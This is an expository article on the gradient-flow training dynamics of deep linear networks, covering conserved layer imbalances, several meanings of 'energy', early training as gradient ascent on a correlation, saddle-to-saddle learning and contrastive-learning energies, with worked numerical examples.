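# Energy functions and conserved quantities in the training of deep linear networks

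## The network, its training equation and four meanings of energy

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. In an ordinary network each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then passes every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A deep linear network leaves that second operation out. With N weight matrices its output for an input vector x is

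f(x) = W_N W_(N-1) ... W_1 x.

A product of matrices is a matrix, so a deep linear network computes a linear map however many layers it has, and linear regression could represent the same map with one matrix. Such networks are therefore "of limited use for general machine learning problems" (*Compressive Sensing*, 2026), but theorists study them for the way they train. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that the error of a deep linear network can stay on a long plateau and then drop quickly, much as it does in nonlinear networks, and that equations can explain why this happens in this model.

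Much of the analysis of these equations uses two tools borrowed from physics. One is an energy, a single number computed from the weights, whose slope determines how they move. The other is a conserved quantity, a function of the weights that keeps its starting value as the weights change. Both terms need some care, because authors in this field use "energy" for at least four different things, and the one a physicist would expect to stay constant changes during training.

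### The network and its loss

Layer l has a weight matrix W_l with d_l rows and d_(l-1) columns, where d_0 is the number of inputs and d_N the number of outputs. The end-to-end matrix is the product W = W_N ... W_1, and the network's output depends on the weights only through W. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) assumes that no hidden layer is narrower than the smaller of the input and output dimensions, so that W can be any matrix of its size. A narrower hidden layer would limit the rank of W, which is the number of independent directions in its output.

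Many settings of the weights give the same W. For any invertible matrix G of the right size, replacing W_1 by G W_1 and W_2 by W_2 G^(-1) leaves the product unchanged. If the N layers are square n-by-n matrices, N n² weights describe the n² entries of W. *The Continuum Limit of the Deep Linear Network* (Pfaff and Uhlenbeck, 2026) treats this redundancy as the source of the model's geometry.

Training needs data and a measure of error. Given pairs of inputs x and desired outputs y, the squared loss is

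L = ½ × the sum over all pairs of |y - W x|².

Expanding the square shows that the data affect training through only two matrices. The input correlation matrix Σ_xx is the sum of x x^T over the training pairs, and the input-output correlation matrix Σ_yx is the sum of y x^T. The derivative of the loss with respect to W is W Σ_xx - Σ_yx. Its negative is the residual,

R = Σ_yx - W Σ_xx.

R also equals the sum of (y - W x) x^T, so its entry (i, j) measures how much the error in output i still correlates with input j. R is zero exactly when W solves the least-squares problem.

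### The training equation

Gradient descent changes every weight by a small step against the slope of the loss, with step size η. As η shrinks to zero, with time measured as η times the number of steps, the procedure becomes a differential equation called gradient flow: dW_l/dt = -∂L/∂W_l for each layer l. Menon (2024), in *The geometry of the deep linear network*, notes that real training takes discrete steps on random batches of data, which adds subtle corrections, but argues that analyzing these corrections rigorously requires understanding the flow first.

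To find the slope, change one layer by a small amount dW_l and hold the others fixed. The end-to-end matrix then changes by

dW = (W_N ... W_(l+1)) dW_l (W_(l-1) ... W_1).

The loss changes by -⟨R, dW⟩, where the brackets stand for multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up. Transposing the outer factors moves them to the other side of the bracket, and the change in the loss becomes -⟨(W_N ... W_(l+1))^T R (W_(l-1) ... W_1)^T, dW_l⟩. Whatever multiplies dW_l there is the direction of steepest descent, so

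dW_l/dt = (W_N ... W_(l+1))^T R (W_(l-1) ... W_1)^T,  for l = 1, ..., N,

with the convention that an empty product is the identity matrix. The right-hand factor accounts for what the earlier layers do to the input before it arrives at layer l. The left-hand factor carries the output error back through the later layers. In a network of two layers the system is short: dW_1/dt = W_2^T R and dW_2/dt = R W_1^T.

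With a single layer, the equation is dW/dt = Σ_yx - W Σ_xx. This is linear in W, and its solutions approach the least-squares answer as sums of decaying exponentials. With two layers, R contains the product W_2 W_1 and another weight matrix multiplies R, so the equations contain terms cubic in the weights, as Saxe and colleagues noted. With N layers, the highest power is 2N - 1. The training equations of a deep linear network are nonlinear, even though its output is linear in the input, because the output depends on the product of the weight matrices.

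In a network with two or more layers, every velocity is zero when all the weights are zero, however large the residual. Cohen and Razin use this to prove in two lines that the loss is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, even though it is convex in W. A convex function with zero slope at the origin would have its minimum there, but the zero map is not the best fit except in degenerate problems.

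The derivation used the squared loss only to compute R. The same equation holds for any other differentiable loss if R is minus the gradient of that loss with respect to W. Menon states the equation in this form, as do Cohen and Razin.

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) shows that, because of this redundancy, no minimum of the loss is an isolated point. Inserting G and its inverse between two layers moves the weights along a continuous set of equally good solutions, which is unbounded because G can be arbitrarily large. This preserves the network's output but generally alters the training equation, because each layer's velocity depends on the individual weight matrices and not just on their product. The exception is an orthogonal G, which rotates or reflects the hidden neurons. Wendin and Altafini prove that two starting points related by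 an orthogonal G stay related by the same G throughout training. With other choices of G, two networks that compute the same function at the start can learn along quite different paths, and most of the theory of conserved quantities is a way to track that difference.

### Modes, whitened inputs and homogeneity

The singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix M as U S V^T, makes the matrix equation easier to read. Here U and V are orthogonal, and S has non-negative entries, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Geometrically, M rotates (and perhaps reflects) its input, stretches it along the axes and rotates it again. Applying the decomposition to the data matrix Σ_yx gives a sum of terms s_α u_α v_α^T. Each term, called a mode, links an input pattern v_α to an output pattern u_α with strength s_α.

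Most exact solutions also assume whitened inputs, which are rescaled and rotated beforehand so that Σ_xx is the identity matrix. The residual then simplifies to R = Σ_yx - W, and training has to make W equal to Σ_yx. This assumption is restrictive because raw inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, are usually correlated. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which compares optimisers on these networks, still lists identity covariance as a requirement for solvable gradient-flow dynamics.

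With whitened inputs and two layers, Saxe and colleagues described the weights by two sets of vectors. The vector a_α collects the weights that lead from input mode α to the hidden neurons, and b_α those that lead from the hidden neurons to output mode α. Leaving out their time constant and an additive constant, the loss becomes

½ × the sum over α of (s_α - a_α·b_α)², plus ½ × the sum over α ≠ β of (a_α·b_β)².

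Gradient descent on the first sum makes a_α and b_α grow together until their product matches the strength of the mode. The second sum penalises cross-talk between modes, and descent on it pushes the vectors of different modes towards right angles. Because of this cross-talk, the modes generally do not evolve separately. Matrix multiplication also does not commute, so the singular vectors of W rotate during training while its singular values change. Exact solutions usually start from special initial conditions where the cross-talk is zero and stays zero.

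Homogeneity does not require these assumptions. A function of the weights is homogeneous of degree N if multiplying all the weights by a number k multiplies the function by k^N. The end-to-end matrix is homogeneous of degree N because it is a product of N weight matrices, each of which contributes one factor of k. The squared loss is not homogeneous, because the targets y do not scale with the weights.

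### Four meanings of energy

When Saxe and colleagues derive the mode equations from "the energy function", they mean the loss. Menon likewise writes E for the function of W that training minimises, and *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* (2022) uses "energy" for the squared error and refers to its dissipation. The analogy is with a ball on a hillside, whose potential energy is its height. Gradient flow always goes downhill: inserting the training equation into the chain rule gives

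dL/dt = -(|dW_1/dt|² + ... + |dW_N/dt|²),

where |M|² stands for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The loss falls until all the weights stop moving. In the language of dynamical systems it is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only decrease along a trajectory.

Other authors use "energy" for a function that training increases, called ascent energy here. *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization* (Tian, 2022) studies contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one sample and different outputs for distinct samples. It proves that a gradient descent step on the loss is a gradient ascent step on "another energy function" if certain weights on the pairs of samples are held fixed while taking the gradient. The negative of the loss is always an ascent energy, so finding another one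 is useful only if it is simpler than the loss.

A third usage comes from signal processing, where the energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values. The layer energy of layer l is |W_l|², the sum of its squared weights. Papers on linear networks mostly call this the "squared Frobenius norm". Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, add it up over the layers to get the standard penalty on large weights. For whitened inputs, Wendin and Altafini find that this total changes at the rate 2N⟨R, W⟩. In their simulations it typically rose from starting points near zero and fell from distant ones, though not always steadily.

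Free energy arises only when randomness is involved. *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* (Chen, Kotwal and Menon, 2025) defines it as F = E - S/β, where E is again a function of W to be minimised, β is an inverse temperature, and the entropy S measures how large a set of weight settings produces the same W. At low temperature (large β), F approaches E. The term also appears as "variational free energy" in predictive coding, a training method in which the activities of the hidden neurons are variables as well as the weights. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) writes that energy as a sum of squared prediction errors at every layer, so it differs from both the loss at the output and F.

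None of these is the total energy of mechanics. *Noether* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) compares gradient flow with Newtonian mechanics, where a particle has both kinetic and potential energy, and their total is constant when the laws of motion do not change with time. Force sets the particle's acceleration, whereas in gradient flow the slope of the loss sets the velocity directly, as for a ball sinking through thick syrup. Without inertia, no kinetic energy builds up as the loss falls, so training dissipates the loss.

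What gradient flow does conserve is the difference between the energies of any two layers. If |W_1|² exceeds |W_2|² by 3 at the start, it exceeds it by 3 at every later time, even as both change. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) credits this law to Du and colleagues (2018). In linear networks a stronger version holds for adjacent layers. The whole matrix

D_l = W_l W_l^T - W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1),  for l = 1, ..., N - 1,

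stays constant. Its i-th diagonal entry is the sum of squared weights entering hidden neuron i minus the sum of squared weights leaving it, and adding up the diagonal gives back the difference in layer energies. D_l is the imbalance, a term that *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) uses for two layers; Pfaff and Uhlenbeck work with the same matrices, with the opposite sign, as a "moment map". Weights are balanced when every D_l is zero.

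Lindsey and Menon remark that having so many conservation laws seems surprising at first, because one expects them in frictionless mechanics and not in a gradient flow. The training equation suggests a reason. A network with N square layers of width d has N d² weights, but at any moment the d² entries of R determine all their velocities. The weights can therefore move only within a space of at most d² dimensions at that moment, whatever the loss.

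### A running example with two weights

The smallest deep linear network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. Its two weight matrices are single numbers, W_1 = a and W_2 = b, and its output is b a x. Let the training data be the single pair x = 1, y = 2, so that Σ_xx = 1 and the target strength is s = 2. The loss is

L = (s - ab)²/2 = (2 - ab)²/2,

the residual is 2 - ab, and the training equation becomes

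da/dt = b (2 - ab),  db/dt = a (2 - ab).

Every point on the curve ab = 2 fits the data perfectly, which is the simplest case of the redundancy of the factors. The origin is also a resting point, but an unstable one. The layer energies are a² and b², and the only imbalance is a² - b². In the (a, b) plane, the curves of constant a² - b² are hyperbolas that cross the curves of constant ab at right angles, and the balanced points form the lines b = a and b = -a.

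The unbalanced start (a, b) = (√3, 0) has a² - b² = 3, and the balanced start (0.1, 0.1) has a² - b² = 0. Their outputs are nearly the same, with end-to-end weights ab of 0 and 0.01 and losses of 2 and about 1.98. The weights begin to move very differently, however. At the unbalanced start, a is momentarily at rest while b grows at the rate 2√3, about 3.46, whereas both weights grow at the rate 0.199 at the balanced start. The loss falls at the rate (a² + b²)(2 - ab)², which is initially 12 per unit of time for the unbalanced start and about 0.08 for the balanced one, some 150 times slower.

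## Writing early training as gradient ascent on a correlation

In the training equation the residual R drives every layer, and R itself changes as the network learns. Most of the difficulty of the equation comes from that feedback. If R stayed constant, the weights would simply climb the slope of the function

E(W_1, ..., W_N) = trace(R^T W_N ... W_1).

The trace here is another way of writing the entry-by-entry product ⟨R, W⟩, so E measures how well the end-to-end matrix lines up with what the network has still to learn. With R held fixed, a small change in the weights changes E by ⟨R, dW⟩. The loss changes by the same amount with the opposite sign, so the steepest ascent of E is the steepest descent of the loss:

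∂E/∂W_l = (W_N ... W_(l+1))^T R (W_(l-1) ... W_1)^T = dW_l/dt.

This holds at any depth, for any data and for any differentiable loss.

E is an ascent energy only while R is held fixed, but R shrinks during training, which changes E. Treating R as a function of W does not solve this. With whitened inputs, R = Σ_yx - W, and the gradient of trace((Σ_yx - W)^T W) with respect to W is Σ_yx - 2W, which vanishes at W = Σ_yx/2, half of the correct solution. Tian's energy for contrastive learning has a similar condition, though some objectives avoid it.

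Near zero weights, however, R barely moves. If all the weights have size δ, the end-to-end matrix has size δ^N, and R differs from Σ_yx by an amount of the same order. Replacing R by Σ_yx gives an energy that no longer depends on the moment:

E_0 = trace(Σ_yx^T W) = the sum over all pairs of y·(W x).

This is a correlation, without the usual normalisation, between the desired outputs and the actual ones. It also appears when one multiplies out the squared loss:

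L = ½ × the sum of |y|², minus E_0, plus ½ × the sum of |W x|².

The leading term is a constant. E_0 has degree N in the weights and the last term has degree 2N, so the last term is negligible near the origin, and gradient descent on the loss is approximately gradient ascent on the correlation.

### How fast the weights grow

The energy also controls the size of the weights. Differentiating the layer energy |W_l|² and inserting the training equation gives

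d|W_l|²/dt = 2⟨W_l, dW_l/dt⟩ = 2⟨W_N ... W_1, R⟩ = 2 trace(R^T W),

where the middle step moves the outer factors back across the bracket, so that they close up around W_l into the full product. The answer does not depend on l. Every layer gains energy at the same rate, which is why the difference between two layer energies never changes, and the total over all layers obeys

d/dt (|W_1|² + ... + |W_N|²) = 2N trace(R^T W) = 2N E.

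Wendin and Altafini prove this identity for whitened inputs by collecting all the layers into one large matrix, but the derivation above does not need whitening. The identity is an instance of Euler's rule for homogeneous functions, by which the dot product of the weights and the gradient of a degree-N function is N times the function's value.

The weights grow when E is positive and shrink when it is negative. When E is zero, their total energy is momentarily stationary, but the weights can still be moving. In the two-weight example, the unbalanced start (√3, 0) has ab = 0 and therefore E = 0, but b is growing at a rate of 3.46, and the weights are moving at right angles to the line joining them to the origin. Wendin and Altafini construct a similar case in larger networks by giving every weight the same suitably chosen value.

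If R were constant, E could only rise, because its rate of change would be the sum of the layers' squared velocities. A positive energy would then stay positive, and the weights would grow without limit. In actual training, the shrinking residual stops this growth.

### The ascent and the real dynamics in numbers

For the two-weight network with target 2 and the balanced start (0.1, 0.1), R is about 2 near the origin, so the ascent equations are da/dt = 2b and db/dt = 2a. Both weights grow as 0.1 e^(2t), so the predicted end-to-end weight is ab = 0.01 e^(4t). The full training equation, which keeps the factor 2 - ab, has the sigmoid solution ab = 2e^(4t)/(e^(4t) + 199).

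| Time | ab under the ascent | ab in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 29.8 | 1.87 |

Dividing one formula by the other shows that the fraction by which the true value falls short of the prediction is almost exactly the fraction of the target that the network has already learned. At t = 1, both are about a fifth. By t = 2, the ascent is useless for predicting size.

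In this network, R is a single number that multiplies both velocities, so training still follows the same hyperbola as the gradient ascent, but more slowly, and stops where ab = 2. When R is a matrix, it shrinks faster in some modes than in others, so the paths differ as well as the speeds.

With more layers, the ascent fails more dramatically. Let three scalar layers all start at 0.1, again with target 2. By symmetry they stay equal, and each weight a obeys da/dt = 2a², whose solution is

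a = 1/(10 - 2t).

This becomes infinite at t = 5. In training, where da/dt = a²(2 - a³), the weights stay finite. The product of the three weights is about 0.115 at t = 4, compared with 0.125 under the ascent, and about 0.58 at t = 4.5, compared with 1. At t = 5 it is about 1.82 and levelling off.

Depth also changes how long the early phase lasts. With two layers the weights grow exponentially, so making the starting weights ten times smaller always adds the same delay. The network reaches half its target at t = 1.32 from a start of 0.1, and at t = 2.48 from a start of 0.01. With three layers the early growth rate is proportional to the weights, and reducing the starting value from 0.1 to 0.01 delays the blow-up from t = 5 to t = 50.

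### Convergence in direction

While the weights are small, they can change direction a lot with little effect on the loss. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (0.03, 0.01), which is 18 degrees above the a-axis. Under the ascent, a + b grows as e^(2t) and a - b shrinks as e^(-2t), so the weights turn towards the diagonal. At t = 1 they are near (0.15, 0.15), at an angle of more than 44 degrees, but the loss has fallen by only 2 per cent. The conserved difference a² - b² is still 0.0008, but its share of the total energy a² + b² has fallen from 80 per cent to under 2 per cent.

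Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, turned this behaviour into a theorem that covers many nonlinear networks too. They consider a network with a single output H(x; w), where w lists all the weights, and a fixed vector z with one entry per training example. Their neural correlation function is

N_z(w) = z_1 H(x_1; w) + ... + z_n H(x_n; w).

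For the squared loss, z is the vector of labels y, and if the network is linear, N_y is the correlation E_0. The logistic loss, common in classification, gives z = y/2, which leaves the directions unchanged.

The candidates for the final direction are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points of N_z on the unit sphere, which are the points where the gradient of N_z is parallel to w. At such a point, gradient ascent changes the length of w but not its direction. The maximum of N_z on the sphere is a KKT point, but there can be others.

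The 2024 theorem on two-homogeneous networks covers models of degree two in the weights, such as two-layer linear and ReLU networks. (ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers by zero.) Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, extended the result to higher degrees, including linear networks with three or more layers. Let the training start at δw_0, where w_0 has length one, and choose a tolerance ε. If δ is small enough, the weights stay within a constant multiple of δ until a time proportional to 1/δ^(N-2), where N is the degree. At that time, one of two outcomes holds:

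- The length of the weights is still at least a fixed multiple of δ, and their direction agrees with a KKT point at which N_y is zero or positive, up to an error proportional to ε.
- The weights have shrunk to a length of at most 2εδ.

The proof rescales both the weights and time. For a deep linear network, write W_l(t) = δ V_l(τ) with τ = δ^(N-2) t. Every power of δ then cancels except one, and the training equation becomes

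dV_l/dτ = (V_N ... V_(l+1))^T (Σ_yx - δ^N V Σ_xx) (V_(l-1) ... V_1)^T,

where V is the product of all the V_l. At δ = 0 this is pure ascent on E_0. For small δ the solution stays close to the ascent over any fixed stretch of τ on which the ascent remains finite, so it is enough to follow the ascent until its direction has nearly settled and then choose δ accordingly. Kumar and Haupt show that for degrees above two the ascent can blow up in finite time, as the three-layer example does, and that its direction still converges as it does so.

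Their theorem for higher degrees requires the gradient of the network's output to be continuous, which excludes deep ReLU networks. The two-layer version allows ReLU, but only for starting points from which the ascent has a unique solution. Where the gradient jumps, several solutions can leave the same point, and some can stay there for any length of time before moving. Linear networks satisfy both requirements automatically.

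A two-weight network that starts at (a, b) = (0.1, -0.1) has energy 2ab = -0.02, and both weights decay to zero along the line b = -a, even though zero weights fit the data badly. This happens only if the weights start exactly on that line, because any imbalance makes a + b nonzero, and the sum then grows as e^(2t). Three equal-sized weights with a negative product also decay to zero, but more slowly, as 1/t.

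In one experiment, Kumar and Haupt trained a network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and squared ReLU activations on 100 points labelled by a two-neuron network of the same kind. The initial weights had a total norm of 0.05. After 50,360 steps the loss had hardly changed, but the weights pointed almost exactly along the gradient of the correlation function, as the theorem predicts. The hidden weight matrix had also become nearly rank one, with a single nonzero row. Kumar and Haupt point out that the theorem does not explain this. In a linear network, at any KKT point with rank-one hidden weights and a nonzero correlation, neighbouring layers are aligned and every layer has the same layer energy.

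In a network with two linear layers and R fixed at Σ_yx, the mode vectors obey da_α/dt = s_α b_α and db_α/dt = s_α a_α, so each mode grows as e^(s_α t) and the strongest outgrows the rest. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, calculate that if the initial weights are random with size ε, the other modes have a size of about ε^(1 - s_2/s_1) when the strongest mode's weights reach order one. For ε = 0.001 and strengths of 2 and 1, that is about 0.03. For strengths of 2 and 1.8 it is 0.5, so the two modes reach order one at nearly the same time.

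### Restarting the ascent at a saddle

Once the strongest mode is large, R is no longer close to Σ_yx. Suppose the inputs are whitened, the strengths are 2 and 1, and each mode has its own pair of weights starting at 0.001. The loss starts at 2.5. Around t = 3.6 the network learns the stronger mode and the loss falls to 0.5, where it plateaus because the weaker mode's weights have reached only 0.04. The residual then contains only the weaker mode. The small weights follow gradient ascent on the correlation with this residual, and the loss falls to zero around t = 6.9.

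The pause occurs near a saddle point, where all the velocities vanish although some directions still lead downhill. The origin is another saddle point. Kumar and Haupt prove that the ascent restarts at certain saddles of two-homogeneous networks trained on the squared loss. They assume that the network is a sum of two parts, one with nonzero weights at the saddle and one with zero weights. If training begins close enough to such a saddle, the small weights either converge in direction to a KKT point of the correlation function, with the saddle's residual errors in place of the labels, or shrink towards zero. The theorem does not establish whether training from the origin reaches the saddle.

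Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that if the initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution and multiplied by α, the training trajectory approaches a chain of paths from saddle to saddle as α shrinks to zero. On the k-th path, the network would behave as if its hidden layers had only k neurons, so training would explore low-rank solutions first.

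Jacot and colleagues proved the first step in this chain. If Σ_yx has a single largest singular value, the weights leave the origin along the path of a network with one neuron per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden neurons. The probability is 1 for two or three layers and at least ½ for more, because the proof has to rule out training getting stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it. The ½ is plausible because flipping the sign of one layer turns the energy E_0 into -E_0. Half of all random starts therefore have a positive correlation, and an ascent from a positive value cannot end at the origin, where E_0 is zero. Jacot and colleagues expect the true probability to be 1. Their escape times, of order log(1/α) for two layers and 1/α^(N-2) for more, match the delays in the scalar examples.

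The same proof does not work at later saddles, for two reasons. First, a random start avoids the bad directions at the origin, but training might approach the next saddle along a bad direction. Second, when the network has more than two layers, the loss curves upwards in some directions at later saddles, whereas at the origin all its derivatives below order N vanish. Jacot and colleagues suggest that adding a little random noise near each saddle would deal with the bad directions.

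Their experiments support the conjecture. A four-layer network with hidden layers of width 100, trained from small initial weights to recover a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries, paused on three plateaus. In a visual comparison of plotted curves, its path followed that of an explicit algorithm that trains networks of width 1, 2 and 3 in turn. They also varied how fast the variance of the initial weights fell with width, using four-layer networks of widths 10, 100 and 1,000. When the variance fell faster than one over the width, wider networks stayed on the plateaus longer. When it fell more slowly, the plateaus disappeared, because such networks start near a solution and far from any saddle.

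Later proofs cover special cases. *Saddle-to-saddle dynamics in diagonal linear networks* (2023), by Pesme and Flammarion, proved the whole sequence for two-layer networks with diagonal weight matrices, in which every input has its own chain of weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the result to deeper diagonal networks and more general starting directions. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that, when factorising a symmetric matrix from a general small start, the product comes close to the best approximation of rank 1, then of rank 2, and so on. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still lists saddle-to-saddle learning over the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes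 it as an empirical observation in linear networks.

In deeper diagonal networks, the strongest mode also need not be learned first. With three equal weights per mode, the ascent for a mode of strength s blows up at time 1/(s × starting weight). A mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.003 blows up at t = 333, before a mode of strength 2 that starts at 0.001, which blows up at t = 500. With two layers, the time depends on the logarithm of the starting weight, so the starting weight matters much less and the stronger of these modes is learned well before the other. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) works out the complete trajectory for a related problem with products of three or more factors. There the components become active in a random order, which the paper shows is equivalent to greedy matching, a procedure that repeatedly picks the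 best remaining pair from two groups.

### Predicting the steps with Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns the restarting ascent into an algorithm that predicts when each drop in the loss occurs and how large it is. The algorithm applies to two-layer networks whose output is a sum of contributions from the hidden neurons. Some neurons are active, and the others are dormant, with weights too small to affect the residual. A dormant neuron's utility is the product of its output and the current residual, averaged over the data. For a linear neuron, this is the fixed-residual energy restricted to that neuron's weights, up to a constant factor.

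The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. The active neurons stand still while each dormant neuron climbs its own utility. The first to reach a length of one becomes active.
2. The active neurons together descend the loss until they settle at a minimum. This gives a new residual, and with it a new utility for the neurons that remain dormant.

It stops when no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a local minimum. In the second step, an active neuron can also become dormant again if the descent brings it back near zero.

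The growth of the weights determines the time of each jump. In a network of degree two, the logarithm of a neuron's length grows at twice the utility of its direction. If a neuron counts as active once its length reaches one, this happens when twice its accumulated utility equals minus the logarithm of its initial length. In the two-weight example, the start (0.1, 0.1) has length 0.141 and its direction has utility 1, so the predicted jump is at t = 0.98. At that time the network has learned a fifth of its target, and it reaches half at t = 1.32. The threshold of one is somewhat arbitrary, but the timing error it causes becomes small relative to the total waiting time as the start approaches zero.

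Kunin and colleagues proved that in two-layer diagonal networks the algorithm agrees with gradient flow in the limit of vanishing initial weights, by showing that the algorithm produces the sequence found by Pesme and Flammarion. Each coefficient is a product uv that starts from u = √2 α and v = 0, and gradient flow conserves u² - v², which stays at 2α². So u can never reach zero, and the coefficient can change sign only when v passes through zero, which returns the neuron to its initial size. An active coefficient must therefore become dormant before it can reappear with the opposite sign.

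In fully connected linear networks, rotating the hidden layer mixes the neurons without changing the function, so Kunin and colleagues replace individual neurons with pairs of input and output directions. They conjecture a formula for the complete sequence of drops in the loss. With whitened inputs, the k-th drop comes at about log(1/α)/s_k, and the loss after it is half the sum of the squared strengths still to be learned. For the example with strengths 2 and 1, the formula predicts drops at 3.45 and 6.91, and the half-way points in training were 3.63 and 6.91. To test the general formula, they trained two-layer networks on normally distributed inputs with unequal variances and a random linear target. The predicted steps closely followed the singular values of the end-to-end matrix, whether or not the input and output correlations shared the same axes. They show this agreement in plots but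 do not prove the conjecture.

The same algorithm describes some nonlinear models. In one experiment, a network with 18 hidden neurons and squared activations learned to add numbers modulo 20, with each number encoded as a shifted copy of a signal made of three cosine waves. The network learned the waves one at a time, starting with the strongest, and the algorithm's numerical prediction closely matched the training curve. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies the method to other tasks built from group operations. Kunin and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its restriction to two layers, and note that many practical loss curves have no visible steps.

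### Why other architectures also learn in steps

Zhang and colleagues asked what linear networks have in common with other models that learn in steps, including convolutional networks and self-attention, the operation at the core of transformers. They start from the loss landscape, where every resting point of a narrow network is also a resting point of a wider one, for instance with the extra neurons set to zero or with one neuron split into two. A wide network can also behave like a narrow one indefinitely. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, and in a linear network any linear dependence between the neurons' weights persists in the same way. Zhang and colleagues prove both facts for deep networks as well as shallow ones. In each step of learning, the weights leave a saddle and stay near the set of weights that act like a network with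 one more neuron, following that set to its next resting point.

Whether training follows such a route depends on the early ascent, which Zhang and colleagues analyse only for two-layer models and partly by heuristic argument. They find two mechanisms. In linear networks, modes grow at different rates because they have different strengths in the data, and all the neurons turn towards the same mode. In models where a neuron's output before its final weight is quadratic in its other weights, as in linear self-attention, growth roughly follows dv/dt = v², so the neuron that starts with the largest weights outgrows the others.

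They tested predictions from this distinction in simulations with three modes. Extra neurons had little effect on the loss curves of linear networks but shortened the plateaus of self-attention, because a larger random sample contains more neurons that start near the top. Making all the strengths equal removed every plateau of the linear network except the one at the origin, whereas self-attention kept its intermediate plateaus. Larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus in both. Linear networks with large initial weights of low rank, plus a small perturbation, still learned in steps but had no plateau at the beginning, because they did not start near a saddle.

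Early alignment does not guarantee later steps. The tanh activation is almost linear near zero, so a two-layer tanh network with small initial weights first develops rank-one weights, as a linear one does. Away from zero, however, neurons with proportional weights no longer act as a single neuron, and nothing leads the network to the next saddle. Linear networks with a single input or a single output also lack these steps, because one hidden neuron is enough to fit the data, so there is no intermediate saddle.

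## Objectives for which the ascent is exact

The correlation E_0 describes training well near zero weights, but becomes inaccurate later because the residual R = Σ_yx - W Σ_xx shrinks as the network learns. If R were instead proportional to W, there would be no target to fit, and a single energy could describe all of training. Some forms of contrastive learning have this property.

In contrastive learning, the two altered copies of a sample, such as two different crops of one image, are called views. The loss is low when the outputs for two views of the same sample are close and those for different samples are far apart, so the network learns to ignore the alterations and keep what distinguishes the samples. A simple classifier can later use the network's outputs.

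### The contrastive energy

Let z_i and z_i' be the outputs for the two views of sample i. Write d_ij² for half the squared distance between z_i and z_j, and d_i² for half the squared distance between z_i and z_i'. Tian studies losses of the form

L = the sum over i of φ(ξ_i),  where ξ_i = the sum over j ≠ i of ψ(d_i² - d_ij²),

and φ and ψ are increasing functions. InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss, has φ(x) = τ log x in its simplest version and ψ(x) = e^(x/τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature.

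By the chain rule, a small change in the weights changes L by the sum over all pairs of α_ij times the change in d_i² - d_ij², where

α_ij = φ'(ξ_i) ψ'(d_i² - d_ij²).

If the pair weights α_ij are held fixed, this is minus the change in

E_α = the sum over i ≠ j of α_ij (d_ij² - d_i²).

For any differentiable network, descending the loss at that moment is therefore the same as ascending E_α. Tian writes E_α as half the trace of the contrastive covariance of the outputs.

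For InfoNCE, α_ij is exp(-d_ij²/τ) divided by the sum of these terms over all other samples, so most of the weight falls on pairs whose outputs are still close together. With τ = 0.5, two other samples at d² = 0.5 and d² = 1.5 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. These weights change as the outputs move. Tian proves that if ψ is exponential, the current α minimises E_α minus an entropy term that is largest when the weights are spread evenly. For InfoNCE, this minimum is exactly -L. As with any loss, training ascends -L throughout, and E_α shares only its slope at the current weights.

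The ascent on E_α is exact for the quadratic contrastive loss, where φ and ψ are linear, because α is then constant and L = -E_α. It is also exact for InfoNCE on a fixed batch of two samples, because each sample is compared with only one other and the weight of that pair is always 1.

Tian compared these losses on ResNet-18, a nonlinear image network, by training a linear classifier on its outputs. The quadratic loss, which has the simplest energy, was by far the worst of those tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy after 500 epochs was 73.6 per cent, compared with 87.9 per cent for InfoNCE. Ascending E_α while differentiating through the InfoNCE weights gave 87.5 per cent, but that run omits the entropy term, so it optimises a different function from InfoNCE. Setting α directly from the fourth power of the distance gave 88.1 per cent. With the larger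 ResNet-50 and batches of 256, this choice led InfoNCE by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 after 100 epochs, but had no lead after 500.

### Principal component analysis in several layers

For a deep linear network, z = W x, and the energy becomes

E_α = ½ trace(W X_α W^T),

where X_α is the sum over i ≠ j of α_ij [(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^T - (x_i - x_i')(x_i - x_i')^T].

The positive part of X_α measures the distance between different samples, and the negative part measures the distance between two views of the same sample. An ordinary covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, but X_α can have them in directions where the alterations move a sample further than different samples lie apart.

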